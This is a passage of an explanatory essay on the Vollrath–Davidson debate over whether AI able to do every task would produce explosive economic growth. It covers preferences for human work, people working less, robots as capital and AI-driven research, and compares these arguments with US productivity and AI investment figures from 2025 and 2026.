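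Even if AI could do every task, people might want some things only from other people. Vollrath asks how AI could improve a massage, a restaurant meal or an exercise class, and says he doesn't want dinner out with his wife to be more efficient. He predicts that some producers will return to traditional methods and advertise how inefficient they are, though he calls this pure speculation. Trammell and Korinek list childcare, sports, the arts and religious services among the areas where demand for human workers may last. They think economic theory doesn't determine what such services will cost relative to everything else.

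Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such preferences exist. People still pay to watch human chess champions, although computers play better. But they think people would insist on a human for only 5% to 10% of current tasks. With an elasticity of 0.7, output could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. In the most pessimistic case they consider, with 25% of tasks and an elasticity of one third, output rises eightfold, so growth averages 30% a year only if the rise happens within eight years. They conclude that a preference for human work is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

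But the 5% to 10% is a guess, and the formula assumes that tastes stay the same as people get richer. Vollrath uses Bezos to argue that tastes change and that rich people choose more things made by hand. If people came to insist on human providers for half of everything they buy, an elasticity of one third would limit the total increase in output to less than threefold.

Erdil and Besiroglu also point out that a limit on gross world product wouldn't necessarily limit everything else. Energy use, chip production and military strength could still grow explosively while people spent most of their money on one another's services.

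## If people respond to higher productivity by working less

Vollrath thinks output might hardly grow even if AI improved every product at the same pace, because people might use their higher productivity to work less. He listed this first among the considerations missing from the draft of Davidson's report. Explosive growth is defined by output, but the report's models of research are about productivity. Vollrath thinks this normally unimportant difference would become very important if productivity grew 30% a year, because people decide how much to work partly by how rich they are. They already work far fewer hours than their grandparents did, most plausibly, he thinks, because they can meet many of their material needs with less effort.

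### Retiring at 35

In Vollrath's example, productivity rises 30% a year and a third of the gain reaches wages, so pay rises 10% a year and doubles about every seven years. Someone who starts work at 21 earns almost four times as much at 35, even without promotions. Their savings also grow quickly, because faster productivity growth raises the return on capital. Vollrath sees no reason why this person couldn't retire at 35. Others might work the 15-hour week that the economist John Maynard Keynes speculated about, or work every other year and backpack in Tibet in between.

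On these assumptions, the worker can afford to retire at 35. Suppose the worker saves half of every paycheck and earns 10% a year on the savings (Vollrath doesn't give a figure). By 35, the savings are worth about 27 starting salaries and bring in 2.7 starting salaries a year, which is more than the worker was spending before. But someone who kept working until 50 would by then be earning about 16 times the starting salary, so a worker who retires early gives up more pay with each passing year.

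If enough people made such choices, Vollrath argues, gross world product might not rise at all. He writes that a 30% fall in labor and capital would cancel a 30% rise in productivity, though a fall of about 23% would be enough, since 1/1.3 is 0.77. But to keep output flat, inputs would have to fall by another 23% every year. After ten years, only about 7% of them would be left, as if people had cut a 40-hour week to less than three hours and stopped using 93% of their machines.

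Vollrath's conclusion requires only that output grow less than 30% a year. If productivity grows exactly 30% a year, any fall in inputs is enough. If it grows 50%, inputs have to fall about 13% a year.

Working hours have fallen much more slowly than that. In Vollrath's own figures for 1950 to 2000, US hours per worker fell about 0.25% a year, or a ninth of a percent for every percent of growth in GDP per person. If that ratio held while pay rose 10% a year, a 34-hour week would still be about 30 hours after ten years. Total hours worked per person rose over that half century, because the share of people with jobs grew faster than hours per worker fell.

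People might cut their work much more once they were several times richer than anyone in that record. The table shows how many years of 30% productivity growth some drastic cuts would cancel, assuming that labor's weight in production is two thirds and that there are equal numbers of people at every working age.

| Change | Labor left | Years canceled if only labor falls | Years canceled if capital falls equally |
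|---|---|---|---|
| 15-hour week instead of 34 | 44% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Retirement at 35 instead of 65 | 32% | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Both | 14% | 5.0 | 7.5 |

If people shifted gradually over ten years to working 15 hours a week and retiring at 35, output would grow about 14% a year in that decade, or 7% if capital fell as well. Growth would not be explosive during those years, but afterward output would grow as fast as productivity again, unless people kept cutting back. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect explosive growth to be delayed, and a weaker reason to expect that it would never happen.

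The example also depends on workers getting a third of the gains. AI that can do their jobs might instead hold their wages down. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an "extreme" scenario for the United States in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. People work less in this scenario, many of them because they can't find a job. GDP growth still rises to 15% a year because AI does the work.

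### Robots in place of retired workers

Davidson similarly wrote to Vollrath that if AI automates the production of goods as well as research, people can work fewer hours without reducing the inputs to production. Vollrath accepted this in principle but didn't think it plausible in the next 50 to 100 years. He understood Davidson to mean an economy that no longer needs much input of any kind, and he expected people to stop using labor long before they stopped using capital.

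Davidson explained that he meant robots taking over from workers, so that capital is the only input left:

$$Y = A K$$

Here $K$ includes the robots. Human working hours don't appear in the equation, so everyone could retire at 35 without lowering output. Vollrath agreed that this is "probably eventually right". But he thought people might then choose to hold less capital rather than accumulate more, and asked how many robot servants one family can use.

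Output in this economy stays flat only if people use 23% fewer machines each year. They would have to leave working machines idle, because ending investment wouldn't be enough. If a tenth of the machines wore out every year and nobody replaced them, output could still grow 17% a year, since the remaining machines would be 30% more productive. Growth would stay below 30%, though, if the stock of machines shrank even a little.

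Investment matters here, as it does with Bezos's fortune. A family with enough robot servants might still buy factory robots for the income, and it would stop buying them only if it had no use for more income, to spend or to give away.

Davidson concluded that the disagreement again came down to demand, because people might be able to have 30% growth without working but prefer less capital and slower growth. Vollrath agreed. The labor-supply argument therefore adds little in the case Davidson asked about, where AI can do every human task, because it applies to an economy that still needs human workers. In Davidson's case, Vollrath has to rely on people not wanting more output, and he had already accepted that they might want unlimited medical research.

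### What AI could do for research

Vollrath calls the use of AI in research and development the "single best argument" for explosive growth. Like Davidson, he thinks AI systems that did research would remove the limit that population growth sets on the growth of research effort. If the stock of AI grew 20% a year, while the number of human researchers could grow only 2%, he writes, productivity should grow about ten times as fast. Even if ideas kept getting harder to find, productivity would still grow quickly as long as research effort grew quickly enough. But he adds that his objections about labor and demand would still apply.

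Ten times as fast is not necessarily explosive. With the estimate by Bloom and colleagues of how quickly ideas get harder to find, research effort that grows 2% a year raises productivity by about 0.6% a year in the long run. Effort that grows 20% a year raises it by about 6%. For productivity to grow 30% a year, research effort would have to multiply by

$$1.3^{3.1} \approx 2.3$$

every year, which means doubling about every ten months. That is roughly how fast the computing power of Nvidia's chips has been growing, according to the estimate that Trammell and Korinek cite. Chips are only one part of research, and doubling them every ten months for decades would take a rapidly growing economy to pay for them. But a rate that no human workforce could approach is not out of reach for machines.

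Vollrath also mentioned a way for AI to raise growth without any new ideas. Robert Solow and Olivier de La Grandville showed that output per person can keep growing through investment alone if machines can replace labor easily enough. AI might make that possible, for instance through robots. His distinction between productivity and output doesn't apply in this case, because the growth comes from adding inputs.

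### What growth rate to assume at the start

Vollrath also objected to how Davidson had framed the question. It seemed to him that Davidson's draft took explosive growth as the default, because growth rates had risen over the centuries, and that Davidson then looked for reasons to doubt it. Vollrath would start from the 1–4% growth since about 1850 and ask those who expect explosive growth to show that it is plausible.

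He illustrated this with his daughter, whose weight tripled in her first year. If it had kept tripling every year, she would have weighed about 2.7 billion pounds at 18, but she weighed a little over 100. Biologists can explain why children stop growing, and Vollrath thinks their theory predicts a child's weight far better than extrapolating from the first year. Similarly, he trusts growth models based on plausible mechanisms more than extrapolations from past growth, and he says it is very hard to make those models produce explosive growth.

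Davidson argued that models struggle to produce steady growth over the coming century unless some parameter has exactly the right value. Vollrath replied that a child's body also depends on hormone levels being just right, and it still stops growing at about the usual size. He added that the criticism applies to older growth models. Semi-endogenous models don't need population to grow at a steady rate, and he thinks the slowdown they predict fits the evidence so far.

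Davidson replied that he had meant to contrast two possible defaults, the steady growth of the last 150 years and the rising growth of the last 10,000. He edited the abstract to make this clearer. Vollrath agreed that the lack of precedent doesn't rule out explosive growth. He noted that someone in 1750 would have had good evidence for predicting 0% future growth.

The analogy is a good argument against extrapolating the long-run curve, but Davidson's main argument rests on a mechanism, the feedback loop between output and ideas. Biologists have also watched many children grow up, whereas there is only one world economy, and people did most of the work throughout its growth since 1850. That record makes it sensible to assume 1–4% growth while people still do most of the work, but it is much less informative about an economy in which AI can do every task.

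### "Like 0% low"

Davidson asked Vollrath how likely explosive growth would be if people developed AI that could replace humans in all tasks. In his 2021 answers, Vollrath put the probability of explosive growth in gross world product at "Like 0% low", and explained why with a line from the economist Alex Tabarrok: "The growth rate in heaven is zero". For explosive growth in productivity, he wrote "probably like 20%?". He thought people overestimate how many products AI could improve.

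Together, the two numbers imply that even if productivity exploded, people would almost certainly work less or change their spending enough to keep output growth below 30%. That is a confident prediction about how people would behave in circumstances nobody has experienced. It is also hard to reconcile with his later concessions about how far productivity might rise and about robots for medical research. He didn't give a new probability in those emails.

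The numbers also leave out the case where output explodes but productivity does not. If productivity grew only 5% a year and the stock of robots grew 25%, output in the $Y = AK$ economy would grow 31%. So when machines can do all the work, explosive output growth could be more likely than explosive productivity growth, the reverse of Vollrath's ranking.

Two years later, Vollrath repeated his verdict publicly in the July 2023 blog post, which was still the newest post on his front page in September 2025.

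### US productivity and AI investment in 2025 and 2026

Recent US productivity growth is nowhere near explosive. Output per hour outside farming rose 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports faster growth in the latest quarter, at an annual rate of 3.6%. But quarterly figures are unreliable. The bureau first announced 2.8% for the last quarter of 2025, according to Wells (2026) in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, but Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* gives 1.8%, apparently from a later revision.

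Investment has grown much faster. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that spending on computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, while GDP grew at 3.4%. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, simulated the effect on GDP with the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, finds that building data centers has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom.

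Spending on data centers and their equipment is now about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Furman counts only the part above the earlier trend, 1.3% of GDP, and assumes that three quarters of it goes to imports, which don't add to US output. Wells attributes nearly 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025 to AI investment, but that figure doesn't appear to subtract imports. Imported chips count toward gross world product, as output of the countries that make them. But even if all $840 billion were extra output, GDP would rise by 2.5% once, while explosive growth means 30% every year.

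These numbers mostly reflect spending on AI and are weak evidence of what AI can produce. Furman describes the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI. They also note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The gains so far are uneven, as Vollrath would expect. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds much faster growth in that sector than in the economy as a whole.

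None of this can yet test Vollrath's claim, which is about an economy where AI can do all human work. Davidson's model also predicts ordinary growth while people still do most jobs. Even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does less than half of cognitive work and growth is 15%, half the rate that would count as explosive.

Forecasts for the next few years have the same limitation. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 冯 (2026) reports that Furman expects US productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% is more reasonable. They expect AI's abilities to keep increasing very rapidly and make no prediction for 2080 or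 2100.
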